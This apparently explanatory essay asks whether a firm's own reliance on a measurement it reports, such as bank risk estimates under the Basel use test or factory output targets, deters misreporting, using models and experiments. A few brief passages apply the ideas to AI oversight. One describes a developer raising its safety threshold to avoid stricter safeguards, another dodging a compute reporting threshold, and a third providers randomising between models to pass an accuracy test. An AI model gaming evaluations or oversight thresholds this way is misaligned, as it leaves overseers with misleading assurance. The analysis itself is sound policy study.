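# Does operational reliance on a measurement protect it from strategic misreporting?

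## The claim that a measurement in daily use is hard to falsify

Regulators often set a firm's obligations by a number the firm produces itself. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to default, and the estimates determine how much of the owners' money has to stay in the business. A haulage firm logs its drivers' hours, and the log determines when a driver must stop. The firm could often ease its obligations by misreporting the number. A common answer to this worry is that the firm also uses the number to run its business, so a bank that misleads its supervisor about default risk will also make worse lending decisions and lose money on bad loans.

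The clearest official statement of this argument is *The IRB Use Test* (2006), a five-page note from the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors that writes common standards for bank regulation. The Committee reasoned that a bank producing risk estimates only for its regulator could have an incentive to minimise its capital requirement instead of measuring risk accurately, and would have less reason to keep the estimates up to date. Using the estimates in the bank's own decisions "creates an automatic incentive" to keep the systems behind them sound. The Committee still makes the argument, almost word for word, in its guidelines *Credit risk* (1 January 2026).

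### What a bank's estimates decide

A bank's capital is the money its owners have invested plus the profits it has kept. *Capital (General)*, a plain-language guide from Canada's bank regulator, OSFI, compares capital to a safety net because it absorbs losses when loans go bad. Regulators require a minimum amount. Banks would usually like to hold less because shareholders' money costs them the most, which Australia's regulator, APRA, attributes to shareholders bearing the most risk.

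A bank's minimum capital depends on how risky its loans are. Suppose a regulator requires capital worth 8 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a percentage that reflects its risk. A €1 million loan then requires €80,000 of capital at a weight of 100 percent and €40,000 at a weight of 50 percent. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's permission supplies its own inputs to this calculation, mainly the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding at default.

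Those inputs also matter to the lending business. If a €1 million loan has a 2 percent chance of default within a year, and the bank would lose 40 percent of it, the expected loss is €8,000 a year. A bank that estimates the chance at 1 percent will charge for an expected loss of only €4,000, which is €4,000 a year too little. The argument for trusting the bank's estimate depends entirely on losses like this one.

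### The use test

The use test dates from Basel II, the Basel Committee's framework of the 2000s, and remains in the current framework (Basel Committee, 2022). Under the test, a bank's ratings and loss estimates "must play an essential role" in how the bank approves credit, manages risk, allocates capital internally and governs itself. The Committee does not accept a rating system that a bank builds only to qualify for the IRB approach and uses only to produce regulatory inputs. Before it qualifies, a bank must also show that it has used a broadly compliant system for at least three years.

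The rule stops short of demanding one number for every purpose. A bank may price a loan on the risk over the loan's whole life and calculate capital from the risk of default within a year, provided it documents the difference and persuades its supervisor that the difference is reasonable. An earlier draft was more prescriptive, but the Committee came to accept that some divergence was possible. Its 2006 note gives four principles for applying the test:

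1. The bank has to demonstrate that it passes, with evidence of where the estimates enter its decisions.
2. Internal use must be material enough to put "continuous pressure" on the quality of the estimates.
3. Where internal measures differ from the regulatory ones, the bank can reassure supervisors by showing that the two are consistent and explaining the gaps.
4. A use counts for more the more it matters to the bank's decisions, and supervisors judge the bank as a whole, so a shortfall in one process need not fail it.

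The Basel Committee also listed warning signs, including a bank using poorer data for its regulatory estimates than for its internal ones, and a rating system that produces artificially low capital requirements, inconsistent with how the bank itself measures credit risk. A bank can show that its regulatory and internal figures are linked by pointing to shared data and computer systems, and to similar models and checks. These links make it harder for the bank to hold one view of a borrower and report another.

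The Basel Committee wrote that the test gives "additional comfort" and called it a supplement to validation, the separate work of checking estimates against evidence. It did not claim that use is sufficient. Its present rules require someone who does not directly benefit from the loan to assign or approve its rating, and internal audit or an equally independent function to review the rating system every year. Supervisors would have little need for these checks if they thought the automatic incentive was enough.

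European insurance supervisors made the same argument more bluntly. In *L2 Advice on Tests and Standards internal model approval* (2009), CEIOPS, the committee then advising the EU on insurance rules, asked why a supervisor should trust a model that the insurer does not trust enough to use. It went further than its banking counterparts by saying that an insurer must have "one and only one modelling framework", and fails the test if it makes decisions with one framework and calculates its regulatory capital with another.

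CEIOPS also gave an example that weakens the argument. An insurer may use its model to set managers' pay, which is as much an operational use as pricing a policy. If the same managers choose the model's parameters, relying on the model more heavily gives them more reason to distort it. Operational use therefore protects a figure only if the person who controls the figure is worse off when it is wrong.

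### How the protection can fail

Banks' risk estimates are an example of a *shared measurement*, which the owner of a system uses to run that system and someone else uses to set the owner's obligations. The *operating figure* is the value the owner acts on, and the *reported figure* is the value the owner gives to whoever sets or enforces the obligations. The argument for the use test is strongest when the two figures are the same. It can fail if the figures differ, if both are distorted, or if the rule changes.

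*Separation* means using one figure for operations and reporting a different one. A shopkeeper orders stock from a true record of sales and sends the tax office a lower figure. The shopkeeper's need for accurate sales figures does nothing to protect the tax office. The Basel Committee's automatic incentive encourages good measurement systems, but such systems can also serve an owner who misreports. The obstacle to separation is the effort of keeping the two figures apart and the traces this leaves, such as the second set of records. Legal penalties are a separate obstacle. Some carmakers fitted diesel engines with defeat devices, which make an engine behave differently under test than in ordinary use, and much of the effort of separation went into software.

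*Shared distortion* is a single biased figure that the owner both reports and acts on. For example, if a loan officer grades a borrower too safe, the bank uses that grade both to set the interest rate too low and to hold too little capital. The underpricing costs the bank money, which may exceed what it saves on capital. In the earlier example of a €1 million loan, suppose that halving the estimated chance of default frees €20,000 of capital, and that each euro of capital costs the bank ten cents a year more than borrowed money. The bank saves €2,000 a year but gives away €4,000 in underpriced risk. If a competitor's offer had already fixed the price and the bank would have made the loan anyway, the estimate doesn't affect the lending, and the bank saves the €2,000 without losing anything on the price. Operational reliance therefore deters shared distortion only where the figure affects decisions.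 Even then, it may not deter a loan officer who can collect a bonus this year and leave the losses to the shareholders.

A *change to the rule* alters what follows from a measurement without altering the measurement itself. For example, an AI developer might find that its model has reached the level at which its own published safety rules require stricter safeguards, and respond by raising that level. The change may be justified, since thresholds can be badly drawn. Whether or not it is, the developer has falsified nothing and can keep using an accurate figure, but its rules no longer require the stricter safeguards.

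All of these differ from a *real response*, which is a change in the activity itself, made to alter an honest reading. A bank that stops lending to shaky companies lowers its capital requirement truthfully, because its loans have become safer. The rule-maker often wants such a response, but not always, as when a developer ends a training run just short of a reporting threshold. The reading is correct in both cases. A careful outsider who repeated the measurement would confirm the reported figure after a real response and contradict it after separation or shared distortion. The outsider would also confirm the figure after a change to the rule, and would notice the change only by comparing the old rule with the new one.

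An owner may also rely on only part of a record. Government statisticians meet this problem when they use administrative data, the records that public bodies keep to do their work. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Quality Assurance and Audit Arrangements for Administrative Data* (2014), Ed Humpherson, the Authority's head of assessment, was "surprised" at how many statisticians assumed that such data needed little challenge. The Authority pointed out that a local office may need exact payment entries but care much less about the demographic details beside them. Reliance on the payments gives no assurance about the demographics. The Authority also warned that performance targets can distort what staff write down, even in records that an organisation works from.

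### Telling misreporting from honest error

Every measurement is wrong to some degree, but strategic misreporting means giving a false figure because the true one would harm the reporter's interests. The IAASB, which writes international auditing standards, similarly separates fraud from error in *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) by whether the underlying action was intentional. It warns that procedures good at detecting error may not detect fraud, and that managers can often override the controls that restrain other employees.

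The distinction between error and deliberate misreporting matters for the use test. Relying on a measurement is a decent remedy for error, because an owner who keeps making bad decisions has a reason to find out why. That reason doesn't apply to a deliberate misreport, because the owner already knows about it.

Recording errors and deliberate misreporting can look identical from the outside. Police forces in England and Wales use their crime records in their work, yet an inspectorate's audit found that they had followed the recording rules only 81 percent of the time. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data*, roughly one in five crimes reported by the public had not been recorded correctly. Mistakes by overworked desk officers could produce that result, as could manipulation by commanders with targets to meet, and the percentage alone is not enough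 to tell which was responsible.

Researchers therefore look for patterns that innocent mistakes would be unlikely to produce. Dartmouth's page *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013) summarizes work in this field, forensic economics, and describes several methods. One is to compare two sources that ought to agree. Another is to rule out the stated reasons for a behaviour. For example, personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised with them, even after researchers accounted for the funds' past returns and expenses. A third is to check whether the behaviour increases when there is more to gain from it.

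Zinman and Zitzewitz (2016), in *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?*, combined these methods in a study of ski resorts. Resorts reported 12 to 23 percent more fresh snow than government sources did. That gap alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, since resorts may sit where more snow falls. But the resorts also reported about 22 percent more on weekend mornings, when more skiers are free to choose where to go, than on weekdays, while a government weather model showed no significant weekend difference. A badly placed snow gauge would not explain this pattern, because its error would not depend on the day of the week. The exaggeration was larger at resorts with more expert terrain, whose customers probably care most about fresh snow, and at those without a money-back guarantee.

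Zinman and Zitzewitz could not establish who had exaggerated. Resort staff typically measured the snow and passed the reading to the marketing department, which published it. The staff might have rounded up, or the marketers might have rounded up or picked the highest of several readings. The data therefore cannot show whether a more accurate figure existed inside the resort. Evidence of this kind is also much stronger about a group of reporters than about any single report.

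Investigators can also compare estimates with later outcomes, as the IAASB requires auditors to do with management's past accounting estimates. Errors in both directions suggest ordinary difficulty in forecasting. Errors that repeatedly fall in the profitable direction deserve suspicion, though an honest forecaster with a flawed method can also make them. A study of German bank loans similarly compared predicted defaults with actual ones. If the owner keeps one figure for internal use and reports another, investigators may find better evidence in the internal record, which shows what the owner believed at the time. If the same distorted figure serves both purposes, there is no truer record to find, so investigators have to rely more on later outcomes and independent measurements.

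### The cases

All the measurements in the table are both used in operations and reported to others, though the owner's need for accuracy varies widely. The last column matters because an outsider who sees the figure and has a use for it can make it harder for the owner to report one figure and use another.

| What is measured | Who operates on it | What it obliges the owner to do | Who else sees it |
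|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a bank's loans | The bank, in approving and pricing credit | Hold capital | Supervisors and auditors |
| Water, gas or electricity used | The supplier, in billing and running its network | Charge or pay for the amount used | The customer |
| Sales through a shop till | The shopkeeper, in managing cash and stock | Pay tax | The customer, from the receipt |
| Patients' diagnoses | Clinicians, in choosing treatment | Bill in line with the recorded illness | Insurers and other clinicians |
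| A company's profits | Managers, in deciding where to invest | Pay tax and inform investors | Auditors and tax officials |
| Output under a central plan | Factory managers and planners | Meet a production target | Whoever receives the goods |
| A diesel engine's emissions | The maker, through the engine's control software | Meet a legal limit | Testing authorities |
| Truck drivers' hours | The haulage firm, in scheduling work | Give drivers rest | Drivers and inspectors |
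| An AI model's dangerous capabilities | The developer, in deciding on release | Apply stronger safeguards | Outside evaluators, if the developer admits them |
| Computing power used to train an AI model | The developer, in planning and budgeting | Notify regulators above a threshold | The cloud provider, if the developer rents its computers |

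## Models of when reliance makes misreporting costly

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much misreporting an owner's reliance on a measurement prevents, and why it prevents little when the owner can easily report one figure and use another.

### A bank with two figures

Suppose a bank knows that 20 of every 1,000 borrowers will default in a year. Its operating figure, which it uses to price loans, can differ from its reported figure. Four amounts, in thousands of euros a year, determine what the bank does:

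- For each unit by which the report understates the risk, the bank saves *t* in capital costs.
- Acting on a figure that is wrong by *a* costs *ka*²/2 in bad lending decisions. A large *k* means that the bank relies heavily on the figure.
- Keeping the reported figure a distance *d* from the operating figure costs *cd*²/2. A large *c* means that separation is expensive.
- A report that is wrong by *b* brings expected penalties of *pb*²/2.

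Because the errors are squared, doubling an error quadruples the resulting loss. The understatement in the report equals the error in the operating figure plus the distance between the two figures, so *b* = *a* + *d*.

For any understatement *b*, the bank looks for the cheapest mix of *a* and *d*. In the cheapest mix, one more unit of either costs the same, so *ka* = *cd*. This gives *a* = *cb*/(*k* + *c*), and the two costs together come to *kc*/(*k* + *c*) × *b*²/2. One more unit of understatement then saves the bank *t* and costs it *b* × (*p* + *kc*/(*k* + *c*)). The bank lowers its report until the saving and the cost are equal, which happens at

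*b* = *t* / (*p* + *kc*/(*k* + *c*)).

The fraction *kc*/(*k* + *c*) is always smaller than both *k* and *c*, so the smaller of the two limits how much reliance can protect a report. Raising the larger one adds little protection. The combined stiffness of two springs joined end to end follows the same formula.

The table shows the result when each unit of understatement saves the bank 10 and the true figure is 20.

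| Case | *k* | *c* | *p* | Bank acts on | Bank reports | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation is impossible | 5 | – | 0 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Separation is cheap | 5 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| Separation is cheap, reliance is ten times stronger | 50 | 1 | 0 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Separation costs more | 5 | 5 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 4 |
| Separation is cheap, with penalties | 5 | 1 | 1 | 19.1 | 14.5 | 5.5 |

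If the bank has to use a single figure, it understates the risk by 2. This is the shared distortion described earlier, and reliance keeps it small. If the bank can cheaply keep a second figure, the understatement rises to 12. Making the bank rely ten times more heavily on its figure then reduces the understatement only to 10.2, while a modest penalty reduces it to 5.5.

With no penalties, the formula simplifies to *b* = *t*/*k* + *t*/*c*. Stronger reliance shrinks only *t*/*k*, the error in the figure that the bank acts on. In the third case, the truth is 20, and the bank acts on 19.8 but reports 9.8. A supervisor who checked only whether the bank lends on good information would be falsely reassured. The Basel Committee's advice to look for shared data and computer systems may do more good than the requirement of use, because shared systems raise *c*.

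One of the three assumptions that matter in the model is that small lies cost the bank almost nothing. This follows from the model's squared terms and means that the bank always lies a little. If even the first unit of understatement cost the bank 12 and saved it only 10, the bank would report honestly.

The model also leaves out the fixed cost of setting up a second record. In the second case, the bank saves 120, loses 10 through bad decisions and spends 50 on separation, for a net gain of 60, compared with 10 from a single figure. The bank would therefore return to a single figure if the set-up cost were above 50. If it were lower, the bank would pay it and still understate by 12. Software that produces false figures automatically probably costs a lot to set up and little for each further lie.

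Finally, the model assumes the bank acts as one person. If a manager gets credit for the whole capital saving but bears only half the loss from bad lending, *k* falls from 5 to 2.5 and the understatement in the single-figure case doubles to 4.

### Obligations that start at a threshold

Some obligations apply in full when the measurement is above a threshold and not at all when it is below. Let *G* be the value of avoiding such an obligation, and let *K* = *p* + *kc*/(*k* + *c*) be the combined resistance to misreporting. An owner who is *x* above the threshold has to understate by *x* to escape the obligation, which costs *Kx*²/2. This is worthwhile if *x* is less than the square root of 2*G*/*K*.

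If *G* is 10 and there are no penalties, owners up to 2 units above the threshold misreport when separation is impossible and *k* is 5. If separation is easy (*c* = 1), the range widens to 4.9, and making reliance ten times stronger narrows it only to 4.5. Halving the range takes four times the resistance because the range is inversely proportional to the square root of resistance.

A threshold also changes who misreports. When savings rise steadily as the reported figure falls, every owner understates a little. With a threshold, owners far above it report honestly because they would lose more than they saved by understating enough to reach it, and owners below it have nothing to gain. Owners just above it understate by only enough to reach it. Their reports bunch at the threshold, and each misreport may be small enough to pass for ordinary error.

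A regulator who expects this can lower the threshold to compensate. Suppose it wants the obligation to apply above 100, and owners will underreport by up to 2. If it sets the threshold at 98, owners between 98 and 100 report 98 and avoid the obligation, while owners above 100 report truthfully because they would have to underreport by more than 2 to avoid it. The obligation then falls on exactly the intended owners, although some of the reports are false.

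*Test Design Under Falsification* (Skreta and Perez-Richet, 2021) gives an example of the same kind. An approver uses a test to decide whom to accept, and applicants can pay to fake the quality it measures. Applicants are worth −3, 1 or 3 to the approver. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and faking costs 0.2 per unit of exaggeration. If the test passes only 3s, the 1s pay 0.4 to look like 3s, but the −3s would have to pay 1.2, which is more than approval is worth to them. The approver therefore accepts exactly the applicants it wants, the 1s and the 3s. If the test also passes 1s, the −3s pay 0.8 to look like 1s and are accepted too. The stricter test works better because it is set with the expectation that the 1s will cheat. But 1s who refuse to cheat are rejected, and the approver has to know roughly what faking costs.

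No test helps the approver much when faking costs very little. Skreta and Perez-Richet also consider a case with only good and bad applicants, where the approver would reject everyone if there were no test. If faking costs a bad applicant 30 percent of what approval is worth, the approver's best test passes good applicants only 30 percent of the time and never passes bad ones. If it passed good applicants more often, bad applicants would gain by posing as good ones. When faking costs nothing, the test gives the approver no useful information.

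These results assume that the approver can't see how much cheating there is. If it can, heavy cheating makes a pass less convincing, which reduces the gain from cheating. With two kinds of applicant, a well-designed test then gives the approver at least half the benefit of full information, even if faking takes no effort or resources.

Skreta and Perez-Richet list costs of faking that include fines, defeat devices, hiding income, lost reputation and discomfort at lying. None of these costs arises because the applicant needs an accurate figure.

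Owners can also pass a threshold without falsifying anything. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, proved that a regulator can admit exactly those AI providers that meet a requirement only if every random mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a rule requires 70 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90 percent for the first group and 60 for the second, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that picks between them with equal probability for each user scores 75 percent for both groups and passes. The reading is correct, so this is a real response, but neither model has improved.

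### Making the obligation depend less on the report

Lowering the savings from misreporting also reduces it. In the illustrative model, halving *t* halves the understatement. But the obligation then follows true risk less closely, so safe banks hold more capital than they need and risky banks hold less than they need.

Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, worked out this trade-off for a contract between someone who dislikes risk and has an uncertain income, and someone who can absorb risk easily. Ideally the second would insure the first completely, but the first can falsify the income at a cost. Lacker and Weinberg looked for the best contract that gives no reason to falsify. For a broad range of falsification costs, its terms are the same for all the lowest incomes, and above them payments change by less than a dollar for each extra dollar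 of income. Preventing falsification therefore leaves the insurance incomplete.

Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may require some falsification, though not at the highest incomes. Eliminating the remaining falsification can reduce the value of the insurance by more than the falsification costs.

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, applied this approach to banks. In his model, a bank knows which risk model is correct but can report a more optimistic one, which lets it lend more against the same capital. Misreporting is costly because the bank needs time to convince its supervisor and because a wrong model "may lead to some wrong decisions". The use test relies on the second cost. Colliard combines the two in a single term, so his results show the effect of the total cost but not how much of that cost comes from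 reliance.

Colliard finds that when the supervisor can't impose penalties, capital requirements should respond less to reported risk than they would if the supervisor knew the true risk. The less it costs a bank to misreport, the weaker that response should be.

A supervisor can do better by penalizing a bank whose later losses were unlikely under the model it reported. If the competing models make sufficiently different predictions, this secures honest reports even when misreporting costs the bank nothing. Regulators already use a version of this for trading risk, requiring banks to hold more capital if their losses exceed their own forecasts too often. Checking forecasts is harder for loans, because the forecasts usually cover a year and there is little data to compare them with.

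Penalties face a more basic problem when models differ only about rare, severe losses. An optimistic report lets a bank operate with little capital, so the losses that would expose the report may also bankrupt the bank, leaving nothing to fine. In the illustrative model, *p* would be close to zero for the risks that supervisors worry about most. Colliard's remedies are all unattractive. The supervisor could bail out only those failing banks that had reported high risk, require enough capital that banks survive to be punished, or pay banks to admit that they are risky.

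A popular alternative is a leverage ratio, a minimum amount of capital that ignores risk. For a single bank it reduces misreporting, since a bank gains nothing by reporting a risk so low that the minimum applies. With many banks, Colliard finds that it can lead some banks to misreport more. The safest banks have to lend less, so interest rates rise. Riskier banks above the minimum then have more to gain from lending, so they choose more optimistic models that let them lend more.

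Colliard's model also predicts patterns that honest mistakes would be unlikely to produce. In the model, banks report more optimistically when they have less capital, when demand for loans is high, when supervision is weak, and when capital requirements respond more strongly to reported risk.

The analysis so far assumes that the supervisor wants accurate reports. Colliard (2019), the later, published version of the paper, considers a national supervisor that would choose different capital ratios from those set by an international authority. Such a supervisor may do best by tolerating biased models, so the penalty for misreporting depends on whether the supervisor agrees with the required ratios.

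### Choosing which model to show

The models discussed so far assume that the bank knows the truth and decides only what to report, but in practice it also decides how much to find out. In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) studied a bank that can build several risk models and show its regulator only some of them. They found that making the hidden models easier to discover can lead the bank to produce less information.

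In the worked example, a bank has debts of 1 and can invest 1 in a project that pays 2 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. There are four equally likely situations. Shareholders sometimes want to invest when the project is bad overall, because lenders bear part of the loss if it fails.

| Situation | Chance of success | Overall gain from investing | Shareholders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.8 | −0.17 |
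| 2 | 40% | −0.2 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | −0.2 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | +0.6 | +0.60 |

Situations 2 and 3 differ because the bank's other assets are worth more in situation 3, so its shareholders have more to lose. The regulator wants investment only in situation 4, while the shareholders want it in situations 2 and 4.

The bank can build a detailed model, which identifies the situation, or a crude one, which shows only whether it is situation 1. Suppose the regulator sees everything the bank builds. With the detailed model, the regulator permits investment only in situation 4, and shareholders gain 0.15 on average. With the crude model, the regulator permits investment in situations 2, 3 and 4, because investing across those three is worthwhile on average, and shareholders gain 0.185. So the bank builds only the crude model, and unknowingly invests in situation 3, where neither side wants investment.

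If the regulator doesn't look for hidden models, the bank builds both a crude model and a detailed one, and shows the regulator only the crude one. It gets permission in 2, 3 and 4, but uses the detailed model to stay out of 3. Shareholders gain 0.205. The overall gain, which also counts lenders, doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, so the regulator does better by tolerating the second model.

The result reverses if the bank owes 0.8 instead of 1. Shareholders can pass less of the loss on to lenders, so they benefit more from avoiding bad projects. They gain 0.15 from the detailed model even if the regulator sees it, compared with 0.125 from the crude one, so the bank builds the detailed model. Full inspection raises the overall gain to 0.15.

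Leitner and Yilmaz find that full inspection is best when the bank gains a lot from better information, because the bank will then produce it anyway. Full inspection is also best when the bank gains very little, because the regulator could encourage good models only by almost never looking at them, and would then learn almost nothing. In between, the regulator should look only some of the time. Penalties, like inspection, can discourage banks from building good models. If the regulator punishes banks for knowingly making bad investments, a detailed model becomes evidence against the bank that built it.

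This qualifies the illustrative model, in which raising the cost of separation always improved the report. It also conflicts with the European insurance supervisors' demand for a single modelling framework, since Leitner and Yilmaz find that two sets of models are sometimes better. But their bank withholds information and never fabricates it, so the crude model is accurate but incomplete. The regulator must also be able to commit to not looking, which would be hard to sustain after a bank failure. The example proves that inspection can reduce what a bank knows, but doesn't show how often this happens. Multinational firms face a similar choice when they decide whether to use the same internal prices for management and for tax.

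### Paying for accurate forecasts

If relying on a figure doesn't give its owner enough reason to report it accurately, the recipient can pay for accuracy directly. Soviet planners tried this from 1971. They needed to know in advance what each factory would produce, because other factories depended on its output. But managers earned bonuses for meeting their targets, so they understated what they could produce to get easy ones.

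The reform let the factory choose its own target, with a bonus formula that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners first set a tentative target and a bonus for meeting it. Each unit that the factory adds to the target raises the planned bonus by β. At the end of the year, each unit above the chosen target earns α, and each unit short of it loses γ. The formula rewards the factory for setting an accurate target if α < β < γ. An extra unit of output then earns more if the factory included it in the target, but including a unit that it fails to produce loses more than it added to the planned bonus.

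Suppose the tentative target is 100 units, with a bonus of 1,000 roubles, and α, β and γ are 7, 10 and 13. These values follow the Soviet instructions, which put α at least 30 percent below β and γ at least 30 percent above it. A factory that knows it can produce 120 has these choices:

| Target it chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 120 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | +140 | 1,140 |
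| 120 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 140 | 1,400 | −260 | 1,140 |

The factory earns the most by reporting an honest target. If it is unsure of its output, it does best to choose a target it has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of reaching. Here that chance is 3/6, so the factory reports its median forecast. Raising γ to 16 increases the chance to two-thirds and makes the forecast more cautious.

Under the formula, a manager loses by forecasting either too high or too low, which is the incentive that operational reliance is supposed to provide, and the planner can set the size of the loss. But the formula works only with a trustworthy count of what the factory eventually produced, because a manager who can falsify that count can make any forecast look accurate.

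Companies have a similar problem when they use salespeople's knowledge of the market to plan production, because salespeople may benefit from a low sales target. Chen (2005), in *Salesforce incentives, market information, and production/inventory planning*, says that perhaps the best-known solution is a scheme Gonik published in 1978. Gonik designed and implemented it to draw out what salespeople knew and encourage them to work hard.

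The main objection to such formulas is that next year's target usually depends on this year's results. If the Soviet planners respond to an output of 120 by making 120 the new tentative target, with the bonus still at 1,000, the honest factory loses 200 roubles in every later year, so it would have done better to hide how much it could produce. Weitzman acknowledged this "ratchet" problem but left it out of his calculations, though he thought fixing the terms for five years at a time would make it less acute. Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977) began to analyse it with a two-period version in which planners adjust later targets to past performance. University lecture slides by Grigoriadis state that the scheme failed in practice for this reason, but they give only a brief verdict, not a study.

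*Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) provides better evidence on ratchets. It examines a 2016 reorganisation at CCU, a Chilean drinks company, that changed how some salespeople got their monthly goals. Supervisors had previously set these goals as they liked, and some raised them sharply after good results while others hardly did. Afterwards everyone had the same formula. An extra 100 cases sold in one month raised the goals for the next three months by 25, 15 and 10 cases and the goal for the same month a year later by 50, so each extra case sold raised later goals by a total of one case.

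The change weakened the ratchet for some salespeople and strengthened it for others, so Bojilov and colleagues could compare the two groups. Reducing the ratchet by one standard deviation, a typical difference between supervisors, raised sales by an average of 19 percent. Salespeople also sold less as they approached their goals. They sold 11.8 percent less on days when they had reached 90 to 100 percent of the month's goal than on days when they were below 80 percent. Past 120 percent they sold 27 percent less, although a cap on commission at 125 percent may explain part of that. The comparison between supervisors is stronger evidence, because the pay rules, including the cap, stayed the same.

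The size of the effect may differ at other firms. CCU is the largest drinks producer in Chile, and its salespeople had few comparable employers to move to. Bojilov and colleagues review earlier laboratory work in which people held back output only when competition was low. Still, the cost at CCU was large, and it arose without anyone having to falsify a sales figure, because the salespeople kept their future goals down by selling less.

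## Experiments with budgets, forecasts and auditors

Companies often judge managers against budgets that the managers themselves proposed. As with Soviet production targets, this rewards *slack*, the deliberate understating of what a unit can produce or earn, or overstating of what it will cost. Accounting researchers study slack in laboratory experiments, where they can add a second use for a budget and hold everything else constant. Some of these experiments come close to testing whether using a number operationally keeps people from misreporting it.

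### A second use that pulls the other way

In *Using budgets for performance evaluation*, Fisher, Maines and colleagues (2002) had subordinates propose budgets and then perform a task. All versions of the experiment used the budgets to judge performance, and some also used them to decide who received scarce resources. Using budgets for both purposes eliminated slack and increased the subordinates' effort and performance.

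Sprinkle, one of the experimenters, and Williamson later explained the result in *Experimental Research in Managerial Accounting* (2007). In their account, a production manager whose bonus depends on beating the budget wants to understate what the factory can make. But if head office also uses the budget proposals to allocate resources, a manager who proposes too little looks inefficient and gets less.

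Giving a manager opposing incentives is different from making the manager need an accurate figure. Suppose a factory can make 120 units and its manager proposes the budget. The manager gains €10 for each unit of output above the budget and loses €10 for each unit below it. Head office may also allocate staff and equipment according to the proposal, so that each proposed unit brings the manager resources worth €6 in one case and €15 in another. Alternatively, the manager may have to run the factory on the proposed figure and lose €15 for each unit by which it is wrong. The table shows how much the manager gains or loses compared with an honest proposal, assuming that the factory makes 120 units in every case.

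| What depends on the proposal | Propose 100 | Propose 120 | Propose 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus only | +€200 | 0 | −€200 |
| Bonus, and resources worth €6 a unit | +€80 | 0 | −€80 |
| Bonus, and resources worth €15 a unit | −€100 | 0 | +€100 |
| Bonus, and a loss of €15 per unit of error | −€100 | 0 | −€500 |

A manager who needs an accurate figure badly enough earns the most by reporting honestly, and this remains true as the need grows. Opposing incentives are harder to set correctly. The manager understates when the resources are worth €6 a unit and overstates when they are worth €15. At exactly €10 the incentives cancel out, and the manager has no financial reason to prefer the truth to any other figure. Real incentives are rarely this simple, and a manager who cares more about the first extra machine than the tenth may settle on a middle figure, which need not be the true one.

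The two uses evidently balanced each other in the experiment, since slack disappeared. A company with larger bonuses or less scarce resources might get a different result.

One advantage of opposing incentives over a need for accuracy is that they still work when a manager keeps the true figure separate from the reported one. The manager loses resources because of the reported figure, so privately knowing the true one doesn't help. In the earlier model, a bank that could cheaply keep two figures understated its risk by 12, and heavier reliance barely helped. If each unit of understatement instead cost the bank 6 of the 10 it saved, the understatement would fall to 4.8. If it cost the bank 15, the bank would overstate its risk by 6.

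Fisher and colleagues showed that budget slack can disappear when a low report leaves the reporter with fewer resources. The banking use test depends on a different mechanism, a need for accuracy, so the experiment supports it only indirectly.

Adding a second use for a measurement can also strengthen the incentive to misreport it. Sprinkle and Williamson give the example of a manager who has to keep a department's spending within budget. Overstating costs may bring the department more money, and it makes the budget easier to meet. Both uses therefore encourage the manager to overstate costs, although a manager who asks for too much may still look inefficient and receive less.

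The increase in effort probably has a separate cause. Sprinkle and Williamson report that people consistently perform better with specific, challenging goals than with easy goals or no goals, and a budget without slack is a more challenging goal. If so, the second use improved the work as well as the forecast.

Fisher and colleagues also found that when superiors did not use budgets to allocate resources, showing subordinates' budgets and performance to their co-workers reduced slack. The co-workers could presumably recognise an easy target because they had similar work to compare it with.

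A company could instead pay managers for accurate forecasts, as the Soviet bonus formula did. According to Sprinkle and Williamson, such schemes generally reduced slack in laboratory experiments, though the results depended on participants' attitudes to risk, how much they knew that their superiors did not, and whether good results led to harder targets. Companies rarely use these formulas. Sprinkle and Williamson suggest this may be because the opposing incentives in ordinary budgeting already produce honest budgets, leaving little need for a special formula.

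### One budget or two

A budget that motivates people may be a poor basis for planning. A demanding target can encourage a subordinate to work harder, but a company that plans its purchases around that target may buy too much material. Economic theory suggests that firms should use separate budgets for conflicting purposes, yet they rarely do.

*Using negotiated budgets for planning and performance evaluation* (Arnold and Gillenkirch, 2015) tested whether a single budget could serve both purposes. In the experiment, a superior and a subordinate negotiated a budget for judging the subordinate's performance. Some superiors also had a planning task that conflicted with this use. Some of these superiors could set a separate budget for planning, while the others had to use one budget for both.

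When the superior also had to plan, subordinates proposed higher budgets and performed better after the negotiation. Both effects tended to be larger when the superior had only one budget, especially the effect on performance. Superiors with a single budget lost some flexibility, but the subordinates' cooperation more than made up for it.

Arnold and Gillenkirch had predicted this increase in cooperation. A plausible reason is that a superior who has to plan with a budget loses by pushing it too high, so a subordinate can propose a realistic figure with less fear that the superior will demand much more. The subordinate has least to fear when the superior must use the same budget for planning and evaluation, and so can't set a tougher figure for evaluation.

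If this explanation is right, the superior's reliance on the budget protected it by restraining the superior. The argument for the use test is about reliance by the person who supplies the number, which this experiment did not vary. The result gives some support, but only by analogy, to the single modelling framework that European insurance supervisors demanded. The second budget was a legitimate planning tool, whereas an insurer with a second model might be hiding its real view of the risk.

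### Honesty without a financial reason

People sometimes report honestly even when they would gain by lying, which makes all these experiments harder to interpret. For example, a supplier deciding how much capacity to build may ask a manufacturer to forecast its orders. The manufacturer wants plentiful supply and loses nothing by exaggerating, while the supplier bears the cost of unused capacity. The supplier relies on the forecast, but the manufacturer controls it and does not need it to be accurate.

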